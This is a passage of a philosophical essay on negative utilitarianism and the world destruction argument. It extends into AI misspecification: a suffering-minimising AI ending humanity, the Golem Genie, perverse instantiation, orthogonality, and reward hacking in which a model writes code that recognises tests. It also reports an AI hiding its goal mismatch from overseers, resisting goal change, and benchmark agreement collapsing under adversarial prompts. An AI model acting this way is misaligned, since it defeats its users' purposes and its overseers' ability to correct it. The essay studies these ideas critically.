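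Adding death to the list of evils has a similar problem. Everyone alive will die anyway, and if the world continues, so will everyone born later. Someone who wanted only the fewest deaths would therefore end the world. In an introduction to views that give priority to reducing suffering, Knutsson and Vinding mention that such views can count death as bad, and can count the act of destroying as bad in itself. These additions may help when suffering could be ended peacefully and voluntarily, but they do not guarantee a verdict against the ruler if he may weigh the evil of what he does against the evils he prevents.

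Knutsson and Vinding give several examples of theories with rights or prohibitions built in. One is Ohlsson's "Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs" (1979), which always takes precedence over other considerations. As they summarise it, nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so results in someone else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering. That seems to prohibit killing people to make room for happier ones. It is less clear that it prohibits Smart's ruler from killing people to end unbearable suffering, because he isn't benefiting anyone whose life is already acceptable.

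B. Contestabile's review of *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* describes a more political version, in which human rights constrain every attempt to improve the world. People who give priority to suffering would act like a party in a democracy, campaigning for their policies within limits that also bind everyone else. These rights would block the ruler's plan. Nozick, however, left open whether people may violate side constraints to avert a moral catastrophe, and someone who believes that the future will contain centuries of torture will call that a catastrophe.

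John McDowell thinks that adding clauses to an injunction could never state all its limits. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he argues that no set of rules can capture a good person's understanding of how to live. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes strike her as wrong, even though she has not changed her mind, because she was never following a complete formula. If McDowell is right, an injunction is at best a reminder for someone who already sees things more or less correctly, and we should expect a robot that has only the injunction to go wrong.

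A consequentialist cannot easily borrow this argument, because she holds that one formula covers every case, which McDowell denies. His view also offers little help in a disagreement, since a cruel person may be just as sure that he sees what the situation requires.

### Counting only extreme suffering

A negative utilitarian might try to avoid the world destruction argument by counting only extreme suffering. On this view, a paradise in which somebody will have a mild headache is no worse than an empty world, and nobody has a duty to end it. This is an improvement, because the theory no longer implies that all life should end to prevent Pearce's pinprick.

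But Hedenius's problem remains, because the revision limits what counts as bad without limiting what anyone may do to prevent it. People and animals undergo extreme suffering every day. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a single further case would be enough for the revised theory to require the ruler to use his weapon, if no alternative was as good at preventing extreme suffering.

She could also let happiness outweigh extreme suffering up to some threshold, but that threshold is difficult to set. Contestabile points out that people differ greatly in what they can bear and recover from. Some Holocaust survivors fell into deep depression, while others found new meaning in documenting what had happened.

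Ord has a more general argument against such thresholds. Imagine a series of pains running from a pinprick to the worst agony in a thousand steps, each pain barely distinguishable from the one before and at most ten times as bad. The agony is then at most 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as bad as the pinprick, which is still a finite amount. So if some amount of happiness can outweigh the pinprick, and there is no limit to how valuable happiness can become, a large enough amount can outweigh the agony. A defender of the threshold has to say that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable difference makes a pain infinitely worse, or else reject another of Ord's assumptions. Some defenders accept one of these options, but the ruler's weapon would still be available beyond even a perfectly clear threshold.

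### The cost of leaving limits unstated

If an unstated limit is what makes the killing wrong, critics can ask where that limit comes from. It may follow from the theory, because mass killing makes enemies and usually fails. In that case the defender is repeating the practical reply, and the critic can stipulate a case in which the killing makes no enemies and succeeds. If the limit doesn't follow from the theory, the killing is wrong for a reason that the theory leaves out, and it is false that an act is right if and only if it leads to the least suffering.

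Popper can accept the second alternative without much trouble, because he said that his formula was only one principle among several. His theory is incomplete, since he does not explain how to settle every conflict between the principles, but people live with incomplete guidance all the time. A strict negative utilitarian can't accept the second alternative, because adding an independent limit would mean giving up strict negative utilitarianism, even if the resulting view is sensible.

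When a philosopher offers "minimise suffering" as a criterion of rightness, a critic is entitled to ask her to state its limits in full, even though people leave such limits unstated on posters and in conversations between friends. "Minimise suffering, within reason" doesn't tell anyone which acts are right until she explains what counts as reasonable.

Critics shouldn't demand a complete list of exceptions, though, because if Aristotle and McDowell are right, none exists. A person can know that gambling is the wrong game for small children without being able to define a suitable game. But a defender of the theory can reasonably offer a reason for each limit and be willing to apply it to other cases. Suppose she says that the ruler may not kill people because they have not consented. She should then say what this implies for a toddler who screams at the sight of a vaccination needle, or a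 dog in agony that can't consent to anything. If she answers that consent matters only for people who can give it, or that others may sometimes decide for those who can't, she has begun to state the rule. But if she adds a new limit each time the critic finds an embarrassing case, and never says anything that would help with the next one, no case could ever count against her theory.

The critic has a matching obligation to address any principles that a person has stated alongside the slogan, as Popper did.

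### How people read rules

The defender's joke about the robot assumes that human beings read rules by their purpose. Several psychologists and legal scholars have tested this. Their basic method is to separate a rule's wording from its purpose, which gives four kinds of case. In terms of Hart's park, and assuming that the rule is there to keep visitors safe, they might look like this:

| | Endangers visitors | Does not endanger visitors |
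|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the wording** | A man races his car across the grass | Patriots install a truck as a memorial |
| **Keeps to the wording** | A man gallops a horse through a picnic | A woman walks her dog |

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) used this kind of design in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, describing people's behaviour and asking participants whether those people had broken a rule. Both the rule's wording and its purpose affected the answers, but wording affected them more. Participants relied more on purpose when conditions encouraged quick, spontaneous judgements and kept closer to the text when conditions encouraged analysis. This complicates the image of the robot, because it suggests that careful thought can make people more literal.

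Hannikainen and colleagues reported a larger project, with nearly 5,800 participants across all its studies, in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022). In a survey experiment in 15 countries, people tended to rely on a rule's letter more than its spirit, although the strength of the tendency varied a good deal between countries. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople. In a further experiment, rewarding pairs of participants for reaching the same interpretation without communicating made them keep more closely to the literal meaning. The researchers suggest that in a community whose members disagree about values, everyone can still converge on the wording.

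Children also distinguish between whether someone broke a rule and how badly she behaved. Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw (2019), in *Crime but not punishment?*, found that children were more lenient towards rule-breaking when the offender had not gone against the spirit of the rule. So a child may agree that the passenger in Fuller's station broke the law and still think it unfair to punish him.

This finding is more favourable to the defender. Saying that a man broke a rule is different from saying that he did wrong, and a person who reads rules literally may still refuse to follow one when the result would be disastrous. The experiments also concern everyday rules, mostly about what people may not do. "Minimise suffering" sets a goal and leaves the choice of means open, so a literal reader could do far more harm by following it than by following "no vehicles in the park". It would be rash to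 infer from these results how people would interpret a command like that.

People often stick to the letter of a rule, and lawyers do so more than most, which counts against the claim that only a machine would. If the researchers' explanation is right, unstated limits should work best between people who already share most of their values. Strangers who read a moral theory in a book may not share those values, and a machine may lack them altogether.

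### The Palm Springs bombing

A person may also understand the usual limits and reject them. On 17 May 2025 a bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the suspected bomber and injuring four others. The FBI called the attack an act of terrorism and said that the suspect had nihilistic ideas. That June, federal prosecutors charged a second man in connection with the attack and said that the bomber's beliefs included pro-mortalism and anti-natalism, an ideology they described as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that nonexistence is best. News organisations also described a website, apparently the suspect's, that presented an earlier death as a way to prevent future suffering.

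The case is a counterexample to the claim that nobody outside fiction would move from ideas like these to violence, but it is a poor example of someone obeying "minimise suffering" to the letter. The prosecutors' summary centres on consent and nonexistence, and objecting to being born without consent is different from demanding the least total suffering. The attack itself caused pain and fear and had no prospect of ending suffering in general, so a negative utilitarian who made the practical reply would condemn it. We also can't tell from the dead attacker's stated beliefs how far they motivated him and how far he used them to justify acting out of despair or anger.

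There is also no sign that he misunderstood an injunction. If the reported beliefs were his, he knew that most people value their lives and their children's lives but thought they were mistaken, so reminding him of that view would have been useless. The defender can still say that ordinary speakers mean more by "minimise suffering" than its literal meaning, but she can't rely on every listener to add the unstated limits.

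## The view that the danger lies in programming machines

Someone who hears "minimise suffering" usually cares about other things already, has little power, and lives among people who would try to stop her from killing anyone. A powerful machine might lack all of these restraints. Some writers on artificial intelligence therefore think the robot in the defender's joke illustrates a real engineering problem, even if it is a poor guide to human ethics. The problem is misspecification, a gap between the goal engineers write into a machine and the goal they have in mind.

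In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading textbook in the field, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ask how an AI system could be riskier than traditional software. It could be wrong about the facts, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. It could also have the wrong utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. Russell and Norvig imagine a function that is meant to minimise human suffering and adds up the score over time. Since people will always find a way to suffer, even in paradise, the system's best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the passage in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013).

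Better sensors would fix the missile system, because its error is factual. The system that minimises suffering need not have any facts wrong, and more accurate information would only make it better at killing everyone.

### Why an optimiser goes to extremes

Total suffering is the number of people multiplied by their average suffering. The engineers hope the machine will lower the average by curing diseases and preventing wars. But it could also lower the total by reducing the number of people.

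| Policy | People (billions) | Suffering each | Total per year (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Cure most diseases | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Build a near-paradise | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | – | 0 |

If every person always suffers at least a little, total suffering reaches zero only when there are no people. The machine would also prevent more suffering by acting sooner, because even the near-paradise adds 0.8 billion units every year.

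An engineer who noticed this might tell the machine to minimise average suffering instead, but it could then lower the average by killing whoever suffers most. If three people suffer 2, 5 and 11 units, the average is 6. Killing the third person reduces it to 3.5, and killing the second as well reduces it to 2. The engineer could add further requirements, but each would protect only one of the things she cares about. If she required the population to stay at eight billion, the machine could keep everyone under permanent anaesthetic. If she also required them to be awake, it could look for a drug that left them awake but unable to mind anything.

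In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) states the general rule that a system optimising a function of only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

This happens because the things people care about compete for the same resources. Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of staff time to divide between treating patients and comforting them, and a scheduling program scores only the hours of treatment. The program will assign 100 hours to treatment and none to comfort, because each hour of comfort would lower the score by a point. Russell says "often" because some omitted variables, such as the colour of the hospital's doors, don't affect the score.

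Adding comfort to the formula may not be enough. If an hour of comfort scores a quarter of a point and an hour of treatment scores a full point, the program still assigns no hours to comfort, because moving any hour to treatment raises the score. The program can assign some hours to comfort if the formula values the first few more than later ones. For example, if it maximises log(treatment) + ¼ log(comfort), it assigns 80 hours to treatment and 20 to comfort. So the engineers have to list everything that matters and also get roughly right how the value of each thing changes with its amount.

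Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI compares a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which doesn't reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. The comparison holds for only some errors. In the last formula, lowering the weight on comfort from 0.25 to 0.2 would take about three hours of comfort from patients, but leaving comfort out would take away all of it.

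### The Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use a thought experiment to ask whether any existing moral theory would be safe to put into a very powerful machine. An unstoppable genie tells you that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone explains to it.

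Muehlhauser and Helm describe a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. The Golem Genie has two dangerous properties. "Superpower" means that it can reshape the world in ways no human would think of. "Literalness" means that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values and has no common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm think a machine far better than people at achieving its goals could have both properties.

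They then consider what such a machine might do with various goals:

| Goal | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | It fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | It finds a way to kill all humans painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | It rewires people so that lying quietly on the ground satisfies them completely |
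| Never harm humans | It has no permissible option when everything it could do, including nothing, would harm someone |

The least obvious result is that a machine programmed to satisfy people's desires might change what they want. People's desires are often inconsistent, and one person's desires conflict with another's. If two people want to live in the only house by a lake, a machine can't satisfy both by building or moving anything, but it can remove the conflict by making one of them stop wanting the house. This may be easier for a machine that can rewire brains than running a society in which most people get most of what they want.

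Muehlhauser and Helm also doubt that rules would restrain the machine. If engineers add rules that are separate from its goal, the rules are obstacles to that goal, and the machine could get around them by building another machine that lacks them. If the rules are part of the goal, someone has to define words like "harm". If harm is defined as pain in the nervous system, the machine might prevent it by numbing everybody.

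This is a strong argument against giving a literal and unstoppable machine any of these goals. But literalness does much less damage in a weak machine. A golem that can only polish dishes ruins a dish, and its owner learns to give better instructions. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a later book on the subject, makes the similar point that a catastrophic failure, which leaves no second try, can happen only after engineers have built something extraordinarily competent.

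Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they have not shown that every theory would fail the test, and they list many that they did not test, including Hare's two-level utilitarianism and W. D. Ross's list of duties. Ross gave no formula for weighing his duties, so no one could state his theory to a genie that recognises only precise specifications. A theory can therefore fail the test because it is too inexact to enforce, as Ross's is, or because enforcing it exactly would be terrible, which is the failure classical utilitarians would have to worry about.

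Whether a painless extinction counts as misspecification depends on what the person who wrote the goal wanted. It would horrify an engineer who wanted a world without cancer or war, but a strict negative utilitarian who wrote the same code would have got the outcome she intended. Helping her state her goal more accurately would not protect humanity.

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest giving the machine the goals that people would have if they knew more, had thought longer and had more of the desires they would like to have. They cite Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" as an example. Unlike a fixed list of today's values, this approach leaves room for moral progress. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how to work out these improved values, whose values to include, or how far different people's improved values would agree. A machine might also conclude that reflection would turn people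 into negative utilitarians. Most people would think this unlikely, but the engineers would switch the machine on without knowing the answer.

### Perverse instantiation

The reading-group guide covers *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the same danger "perverse instantiation". In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher explains the idea as a reply to people who think careful programming would be enough. Bostrom worries that programmers will overlook some ways of achieving a goal because no normal person would consider them.

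For example, suppose the goal is to make people smile. The programmers expect the machine to tell jokes, but it could paralyse everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin. If they forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Such examples could be multiplied indefinitely, and Bostrom thinks there may be further methods that no human could foresee.

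*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay on LessWrong, applies this to a machine with an emergency stop. Its "Outcome Pump" is an imaginary device that makes the future its user describes far more likely. The device treats any future in which someone presses its "Regret Button" as extremely bad, which the user hopes will prevent nasty surprises. But as he starts to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it. The device scores this future very well because the button, which was supposed to measure whether he was satisfied, measures only whether he pressed it.

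Another proposal is to give the machine a modest target, such as a million paperclips, so that it might stop once it has made them. Bostrom replies that a machine that reasons about probabilities would never be completely certain that it had reached a million. It might keep making paperclips, or build a huge computer to check its count, to reduce a tiny remaining doubt. The programmers could tell it to stop at 95% certainty, but Bostrom says that this does not guarantee it would reach 95% by a method people would accept.

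Danaher says he does not know what to make of this. Bostrom answers each proposed safeguard with another possibility, and it is hard to tell how far-fetched a possibility has to be before engineers may ignore it. His complaint seems fair. The examples show that a short description of a goal leaves out a great deal and that repairing it one case at a time is a bad strategy, but not how likely engineers are to give such a description to a machine with that much power.

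### Whether an intelligent machine would see the absurdity

An obvious objection to these stories came up in an older dispute. Yudkowsky had suggested that a machine trained to recognise smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy would be clever enough to tell a smiley face from a human one.

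Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, develops this objection. If a person seriously proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains and keeping them in bottles, we would question her sanity. Richard Loosemore asks why anyone should call a machine superintelligent for making the same proposal. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to understand the world extremely well, including its own workings.
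2. It would therefore know that its concepts are vague at the edges, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that its designers may have made mistakes.
3. If its programmers told it that a plan conflicted violently with their intentions, it would have strong evidence that something had gone wrong in its reasoning.
4. In the disaster stories, the machine ignores this evidence and carries on.
5. So the machine in these stories both knows that it is fallible and treats its conclusions as infallible, which is incoherent.

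Loosemore calls the assumption behind step 4 the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and thinks that Muehlhauser and Helm's "literalness" is the same doctrine. His objection is that the machine in the stories has a logical fault, and he insists that he is not assuming that machines will share human morality.

He is right about one kind of machine, the kind whose goal is people's well-being, whatever that turns out to be. If such a machine concluded from some brain scans that well-being consists of dopamine, the horror of everyone it spoke to would be excellent evidence that it was wrong. A machine that ignored that evidence would be bad at learning, and would probably make too many other mistakes to conquer anything.

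But step 3 combines two different mistakes. Suppose a machine's goal is to minimize total human suffering. It calculates that killing everyone would achieve this, and its programmers protest that they didn't mean that. Their protest is strong evidence of what they intended, but it is no evidence that any suffering would remain after everyone was dead. The machine's calculation is correct. The programmers made the mistake when they wrote down the goal, which doesn't include an instruction to do what they meant.

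Bostrom makes this reply in a passage that Danaher quotes: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." Its final goal would still be the one in the code, so the programmers' intentions would matter to it only if knowing them helped it achieve that goal. Bostrom adds that it might have a reason to hide the mismatch while people could still correct it.

People also understand purposes without adopting them. A woman with a sweet tooth may learn that people like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive when food was scarce. Knowing this doesn't make her want only as much cake as she would need in a famine. If she cuts down, she does it because she cares about her health or her teeth.

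Bostrom (2012) gives the theory behind this reply in *The Superintelligent Will*. His "orthogonality thesis" is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

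Bostrom compares his thesis to David Hume's view that a belief, even one about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could believe that killing everyone is wrong and still have no motive to refrain. Many philosophers think Hume was wrong and that anybody who fully grasped a moral truth would feel some pull to act on it. Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume being right, because the machine might have other desires strong enough to override that pull, or it might be brilliant at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths fully.

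He illustrates the last point with a character invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his own future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The character would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but he could still be superb at chess, engineering or planning.

Loosemore predicts that a badly designed machine would notice its contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account. Bostrom gives a reason to expect the opposite. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it usually has a reason to prevent the goal from changing. A machine that minimised suffering could foresee that respecting people's wish to go on living would lead to more suffering. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as when others will cooperate only with an agent that has visibly committed itself to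 keeping its promises.

So Loosemore does not show that the disaster stories are incoherent. But the orthogonality thesis is only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. Whether anyone is likely to build one depends on how engineers design machines, and Loosemore's point about design is better. The stories assume a machine that stores its goal as an explicit statement and searches for whatever maximises it. He contrasts this with a system whose behaviour emerges from very many weak constraints, so that no single badly written line can control it. He remarks that nobody has built a general intelligence of the first kind, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive when he wrote were all of the second kind.

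### Building the doubt in

Engineers could try to build a machine that checks its plans with them. Yudkowsky thinks this is an extremely good idea but warns that it can fail in the same way as other goals. If the machine has to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code, it could rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first.

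A better instruction would be for the machine to do nothing drastic until its programmers, as they are now, have been given a truthful account of the plan and agreed to it. This is much safer than "maximise satisfaction", but it helps only if the machine's understanding of "drastic" and "truthful" is close enough to ours and actually governs what it does.

Russell has proposed a more general remedy in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He would design machines to be uncertain about their true objective, and he expects this uncertainty to make them more deferential and easier to control.

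Suppose a machine assigns a 95% probability to its makers wanting the least possible suffering, whatever else is lost, and a 5% probability to their also wanting people to stay alive. If killing everyone is worth 100 units in the first case and −1,000,000 in the second, its expected value is 95 − 50,000, or −49,905. If asking a question has a value of −1 unit, the machine should ask. It would treat a protest as evidence that it had the wrong objective. Loosemore thinks any intelligent machine must behave this way, whereas Russell expects that engineers will have to design this behaviour.

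The remedy has limits too. If the machine assigned zero probability to its makers wanting people to stay alive, it would have no reason to ask whether they do. It might also stop asking once it became sure, even if it was wrong. The engineers no longer have to write down the correct goal, but they still have to make sure the machine treats it as a serious possibility.

### Arvan's trilemma

Even engineers who agreed on a moral principle would have to decide how a machine should interpret it. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that every usual way of doing this causes problems.

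Programmers could define each word strictly. They might, for instance, define respect for human beings as never physically damaging anyone who isn't damaging somebody else. A medical robot that followed this rule could not make an incision. Marcus Arvan thinks the robot in *I, Robot* that saved Del Spooner instead of the girl shows the same fault. He argues that choosing a different principle would not fix this. In his view, human moral understanding is not strict, so any principle would lead to acts most people reject if a machine interpreted it this strictly.

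Programmers could instead allow the machine some freedom to interpret. But people disagree about what moral principles mean. Different philosophers have read Kant's rule against treating people merely as means as requiring their actual consent, their possible consent, or the agreement they would give from an impartial point of view. A machine free to choose among these readings might choose one that permits something appalling. Arvan's example is VIKI's loose reading of the first law in the same film.

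Finally, programmers could let the machine learn from human behaviour how to interpret moral words. Arvan objects that people steal and murder, so the machine may learn to do the same, perhaps on a larger scale because of its superior abilities. Russell and Norvig similarly warn against fixing a machine's values at a particular date. If someone had built a very powerful AI in 1800 and given it the morals of the time, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and abolish women's right to vote.

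The instruction "Minimise suffering" has all of these problems. If engineers define suffering only as activity in certain nerve cells, a machine can abolish it with anaesthetic. If they leave the word undefined, the machine may treat every thwarted wish as suffering and try to remove people's wishes. If it learns from what people do, it may give animal suffering little weight, because most people change their lives very little to spare animals pain.

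Muehlhauser and Helm describe another way learning can go wrong, even if nobody behaves badly. They quote a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network worked well on the original photographs but failed on new ones. The original pictures of tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A machine that learned about cruelty from examples might rely on a feature they happened to share, such as screaming, and fail to recognise cruelty to people who can't scream.

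The trilemma is weaker than it looks. A machine can learn from what people condemn as well as from what they do. A child who sees her father shout at a waiter and then hears him apologise learns that the shouting was wrong. Engineers can also combine the methods by stating a principle in ordinary words, letting the machine interpret it using what it has learned, and correcting the machine when it goes wrong. Each method may then catch some of the others' errors, although they may all miss the same one.

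Arvan thinks the trilemma has a solution. In his view, people settle what their principles mean by imagining different pasts and futures and then negotiating with one another over several steps. He expects machines that used a similar process to do it more reliably than people, because they could consider more possibilities. Machines may be more reliable at the imagining, but people negotiate partly because they have to live with each other afterwards, and a machine with the Golem Genie's power would not be under that pressure.

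### How language models answer the robot's questions

Today's best-known AI systems are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and then receive further training on how to respond to people. They are much closer to a system of many weak constraints, as Loosemore describes, than to a logical machine with one goal. They also have much of the background that the Golem Genie lacks. A language model asked to "get everyone out of the building" has learned from many examples that the speaker wants them alive.

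In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tested what such models would choose in the place of fictional machines. They took 824 works, including films, television series, novels and scientific books, and used a language model to recall the moments at which an AI or robot made an important decision. The model turned each moment into a question and paired it with the original decision and some good and bad alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. People voted on the answers in a smaller set, and the researchers used the votes to measure how often a model's choices agreed with human values.

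Several of the robots in this dispute appear in the questions. In one, an AI built to produce paperclips could turn all atoms, including those in human bodies, into paperclips. In another, the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* has killed one astronaut and must decide whether to let the other back into the ship. All three recorded votes on the HAL question were for opening the airlock.

The researchers also tested the effect of a "constitution", a list of rules for the model to follow. A language model had drafted the rules from the science-fiction cases, and an automatic process could amend them. The main results were:

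| Who made the choices | Agreement with human values |
|---|---|
| The machines in the original stories | 21.2% |
| Base model, no constitution | 79.4% |
| Model with a constitution | 95.8% |
| Base model under an adversarial prompt | 23.3% |
| Model with a constitution under an adversarial prompt | 92.3% |

The film robot is therefore a poor model of how these systems answer questions about films. Even without a constitution, the base model disagreed with people on only about one answer in five, and adding a constitution lowered the rate to about one in 24.

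Under one rule, the machine shall not pursue goals that conflict with human values, and under another, it should not act solely on its own internal logic without seeking outside views. The Golem Genie could not use these rules, because it would need an exact definition of "human values" before it could begin. A language model can apply them because it can already roughly interpret what people mean. So Arvan's second method, flexible principles, works better than he feared once the third method has supplied the interpretation.

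But choosing from a list is much easier than acting well. One of the answers to the paperclip question is to keep making paperclips regardless of the consequences, "even if it means converting the entire planet into paperclips." Rejecting that answer takes little moral insight. In real work, a harmful shortcut doesn't come with a description of what is wrong with it. The models' training data may also have included discussion of these films and of how audiences reacted to HAL. The results date from March 2025, and a model's choice between written answers may be a poor guide to what a newer system does over hours of work on its own.

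People don't always agree on the right answer either. In *WALL-E*, a robot built to compact rubbish finds a green sprout growing in an old boot and protects it. If the robot had strictly followed its instructions, it would have destroyed the plant that brings people back to Earth. Of the three recorded votes, two favoured protecting the sprout and one favoured compacting it along with everything else.

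### Misreading instructions or pursuing something else

When a language model does something its user didn't want, it may have misunderstood the request. Someone who asks for a "short" summary may want fifty words or five hundred. The user can solve this problem by making a clearer request, or the model can solve it by asking what the user meant.

The adversarial prompts in SciFi-Benchmark suggest a different kind of failure. With these prompts, the base model's agreement with people fell from 79.4% to 23.3%. The model had the same training and knowledge as before, so the prompts probably changed what it used its knowledge of people's values for. If so, the result is a small illustration of the reply to Loosemore that a system can represent what people would approve of and choose something else.

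Other failures involve no understanding. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that its researchers had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. They wanted it to win the race, but it found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. This is specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose. The program had no verbal instructions to misread, and its training strengthened whatever behaviour earned points.

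Language models have both features: they understand instructions and learn from scores. A developer who trains a model on programming tasks may reward it whenever its code passes a set of tests. If the model sometimes passes by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, training will make it do that more often too. A user who later asks it to fix a program may get a fake repair, even though the model can explain what a real repair would be.

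A developer can partly separate these explanations by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, whether a programmer who wanted a working program would be happy with the fake repair. If the answer is yes, the model may not understand the request, and better instructions or more examples might help. If the answer is no but the model keeps producing fake repairs, it has the relevant knowledge. Explaining the purpose again may then do little good, and the developer will probably have to change what the training rewards. The test isn't conclusive, because a model that can answer a direct question about a purpose may still fail to use that knowledge during a long task.

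Language models have changed the argument. Critics of the older stories say that these models understand what people mean and usually do it. This counts heavily against the picture of a machine that takes every word literally. Defenders of the stories reply that they always expected weak systems to be cooperative, and that ordinary good behaviour shows little about a system that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. That may be so, but if nothing today's systems do could count against the prediction, their good behaviour can't support it either. Evidence about what a system does when raising its score conflicts with its user's purpose would be more useful to both sides, because it bears on the system's motives as well as its comprehension.

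## Whether a theory can hold for people and fail for a machine

Some defenders are willing to believe that people ought to minimise suffering but would never program a machine to do it. They need to explain what changes when the agent is a machine. Suppose that a machine with a negative utilitarian goal kills everyone painlessly. These three claims about it cannot all be true:

- Negative utilitarianism is the right criterion for every agent.
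- The machine applies it correctly.
- What the machine does is wrong.

If the criterion is right for every agent, and the literal-minded robot does what the criterion requires, then the robot acts rightly. So anyone who thinks the robot acts wrongly has to deny either that the criterion is right for every agent or that the robot does what it requires.

| Position | Claim rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
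| The objection refutes the theory | The criterion is right | Killing everyone is wrong |
| The conclusion is acceptable | The act is wrong | The intuition against it is unreliable |
| The theory condemns the act in practice | The machine applies the theory correctly | A real attempt would lead to more suffering |
| The theory is a standard, not a procedure | The machine applies the theory correctly | Calculating every act leads to wrong acts |
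| Injunctions carry unstated limits | The machine applies the theory correctly | It follows a slogan and ignores everything else its makers believe |
| The danger lies in programming | The machine applies the theory correctly | Its goal is not the one its makers had in mind |

Most of the defender's replies therefore find the fault in the machine, not the theory. A critic can respond with a case where the machine is not at fault, because its forecasts are accurate, it has no better option, and its makers hold no principles beyond the theory. The defender then has to give up the theory, approve of the killing, or say that the theory is right for people but not for every agent.

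### Two machines

In Bostrom's example, a machine paralyses people's faces into permanent grins because its programmers used smiles as a poor stand-in for happiness. No moral theory makes rightness depend on smiling. A classical utilitarian would also condemn the result, because people with paralysed faces are likely to be miserable. The machine's behaviour comes from a misspecified goal, so it doesn't refute any moral theory.

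Suppose that strict negative utilitarians build a machine. They carefully define suffering to cover animals and any other being that can suffer, and they tell the machine to minimise the total over all time. The machine correctly works out that nothing would leave less suffering than painlessly ending all life, so it does that. A negative utilitarian would find nothing to correct in the result. The world destruction argument applies unchanged, with the machine in place of R. N. Smart's ruler.

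If the code leaves out something important, so does the makers' theory, which is what the critic has been saying all along.

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that reaches a similar conclusion without being given a negative utilitarian goal. He stipulates that it fully respects human values, including the value of happiness, so its goals are not misspecified. The machine discovers that living creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experiences, and that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks. It infers that people already care more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness, though they don't realise it, and concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. People cannot accept this because of what Metzinger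 calls "existence bias", an evolved tendency to do almost anything to go on living.

Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He adds that anti-natalists, who think people should not have children, generally don't demand that anyone be killed, and that his machine may only try to persuade people. Still, his scenario makes it harder to claim that the machine is wrong, since it has made no mistake about the facts or its instructions.

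But Metzinger gets this result partly by stipulating that people already recognise the machine as an authority on ethics. He also denies that there are moral facts for it to discover. Its task is to make people's moral intuitions consistent, and one of those intuitions is that the end of humanity would be terrible. The machine dismisses this intuition as a product of evolution but keeps the intuition that pain is bad, which evolution also produced. Metzinger allows that the claim about creatures' lives may be false, or that a kinder machine might make it false by helping people change their brains.

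### Knowledge, self-deception and power

If a theory is right for people and wrong for machines, some difference between people and machines should explain why. Greater knowledge and freedom from self-deception don't help to defend this view. Hare and Yudkowsky wanted people to follow simple rules because people are ignorant and biased. A machine without these faults would, like Hare's archangel, be better qualified to apply the theory directly.

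*Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* treats an argument about machines as valid for ethics in general, though not necessarily as practical advice to people. It quotes Anderson's remark that "immoral behavior is immoral behavior, whether perpetrated by a machine or human being." Someone who agrees can still advise people and machines differently, but must judge their behavior by the same moral criteria.

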